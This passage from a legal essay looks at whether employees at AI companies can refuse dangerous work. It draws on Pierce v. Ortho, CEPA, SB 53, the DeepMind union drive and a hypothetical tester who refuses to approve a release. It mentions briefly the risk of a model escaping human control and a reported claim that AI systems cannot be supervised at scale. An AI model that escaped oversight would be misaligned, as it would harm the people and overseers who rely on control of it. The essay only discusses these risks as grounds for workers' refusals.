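The majority feared that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. They added that their opinion did not restrict an employee's right to refuse work she thought unethical. But the employer could still dismiss her for refusing, so the right gave her little protection.

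Justice Pashman, dissenting, thought Pierce should have had a trial. He cited four sets of ethical standards for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and complained that the majority had announced a new rule without letting her try to meet it. He also doubted that the FDA was an adequate safeguard, because it might never learn that a safer formula was possible. In his view, a doctor should not have to wait until the first infant was about to receive a dose before refusing the work.

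### How an AI researcher would fare under Pierce

An AI researcher could distinguish her case from Pierce's most easily by pointing out that no regulator has to approve the release of an AI model. The majority relied heavily on the FDA's power to stop Ortho's drug before it reached the public. An employee who prepares a dangerous AI model for final release may be one of the last people able to stop it.

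She could also avoid Pierce's concessions. If she has test results, she should say that the model is dangerous and explain why, without conceding that this is a matter of opinion. But this might not be enough, because the majority wrote that courts should not settle "debatable questions" about research unless the research violates a clear mandate of public policy. A researcher who refuses to train a model because it might later escape human control would have an even weaker case, because her fear is debatable and the harm is several steps away from her work.

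The majority said the case would have been very different if the FDA had rejected the tests and Ortho had insisted on carrying them out. An AI researcher will seldom be able to cite such a rejection, because there is no regulator with the power to issue one.

In New Jersey, refusal alone may not be enough to support a claim under *Pierce*. The state's standard jury instructions require a worker to show that she had a reasonable basis for believing her employer violated the public policy she relies on. She must also have told an outside authority or taken other action reasonably calculated to prevent the conduct. A researcher who quietly declined and let a colleague take over might fail that test. New Jersey's later statute, CEPA, expressly protects refusal, but if the dangerous work is lawful, it must still conflict with a clear mandate of public policy.

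### Refusals and resignations at AI companies

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. They mainly object to Israel and the US military using Google's AI. One employee told The National that staff might hold a "research strike" by stopping work on improvements to Gemini, Google's chatbot (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

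The unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on union recognition, as WIRED reported and Bot Mutiny relayed in *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon, covering about 1,200 people.

According to the employees, DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects they work on. The argument has some legal basis, because when a British union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more.

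A strike over military contracts could also be unlawful if a court considered it political. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped broadcasting staff from blocking transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. But Lord Denning suggested that the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contractual right not to take part in such broadcasts, which is close to what the DeepMind staff are now demanding.

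Other AI employees have acted alone. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. She used sick leave and holiday for what Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, calls a personal "sick-out", and she resigned in October. Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic over the pace of development and said there was no way to supervise AI systems at the scale at which companies train them, according to *Chiar credem, în mod sincer, că IA ar putea ucide toți oamenii*, Antena 3's Romanian account of Reuters' reporting.

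An employee needs no special law to resign, and resigning can draw attention to a danger. But she gives up her income, and the company loses someone who might have noticed the next problem. No frontier developer appears to have published a policy guaranteeing that staff can decline a project on grounds of conscience and keep their jobs.

### Whether a right to refuse is a veto

The strongest objection to a right to refuse dangerous work is the one the *Pierce* majority raised, that chaos would result if a single researcher could decide whether a project continues. Building a frontier model takes many people who disagree about risk, so if any of them could stop the project, the most worried employee would set the company's policy.

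Pashman answered that Pierce wanted only to stay out of the project without losing her job, not to control it. Ortho continued the project by reassigning staff. Stewart made a similar point in *Whirlpool*. This argument is convincing when somebody else can do the work, but less so when the company needs everyone's agreement. Suppose a team has 20 members, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. If any one of them can prepare the release, refusals will almost certainly not stop it, because all 20 would have to refuse. If all 20 must approve it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse and stop it.

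AI companies may be closer to the second case than most employers are. Astral Codex Ten argues that leading researchers are nearly irreplaceable and could get much of what they want just by threatening to walk out. If that is true, they need legal protection less, but the objection is also stronger, because a protected refusal by a few of them might stop a project. Junior testers and contractors need the protection more and are less able to stop a project by refusing to work.

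A legislature could meet most of the objection by protecting the employee's job and pay but not her place on the project. The company could move her to other work of similar standing, as Ortho arguably tried to do, and let a willing colleague take over, but it could not treat her refusal as misconduct. A small company might have no other work for her, and a researcher who objected to every project would be impossible to place, so the law would need exceptions for both. If several specialists refused after seeing the same results, the project might stop, but their refusals would give the company good reason to look at the results again.

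### If the tester refuses to prepare the release

Suppose the tester reports the weak safeguard to her managers, who tell her to finish the safety report and approve the model anyway. She refuses, tells nobody outside the company, and loses her job. SB 53's rule against retaliation would not help her, because it protects disclosures rather than refusals to work.

The workplace-safety rule and section 502 do not cover her either, since the explosion she fears would happen somewhere else. She acted alone, so section 7 probably does not apply. If two testers had refused together and demanded more staff to repair the safeguard, they could argue that the dispute was about working conditions. Their claim would be much weaker if they had objected only to the danger to strangers.

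She would have better facts under *Pierce* than the doctor did, because her own tests show the weakness, the release is near, and no agency has to approve it. She would probably still lose in New Jersey or California because no clear public policy forbids the release.

A comparison with a truck driver suggests that the tester's 1% estimate should not by itself defeat her case. If worn brakes gave a truck a 1% chance of a deadly crash on its next trip, few people would deny that the danger was real, and the driver could refuse the trip. The tester's 1% covers a year and depends on a criminal's actions, but the attack could kill far more people than a crash.

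The researcher would have the strongest claim if she worked for a contractor at an Energy Department laboratory. The department's rules cover injury to the public from any kind of activity and do not require a violation, though she would still have to persuade someone that the risk was "substantial". In her actual job, her claim would be stronger if her employer had promised in its safety framework not to approve a model whose safeguards failed such a test. Approving the model would then probably violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation.
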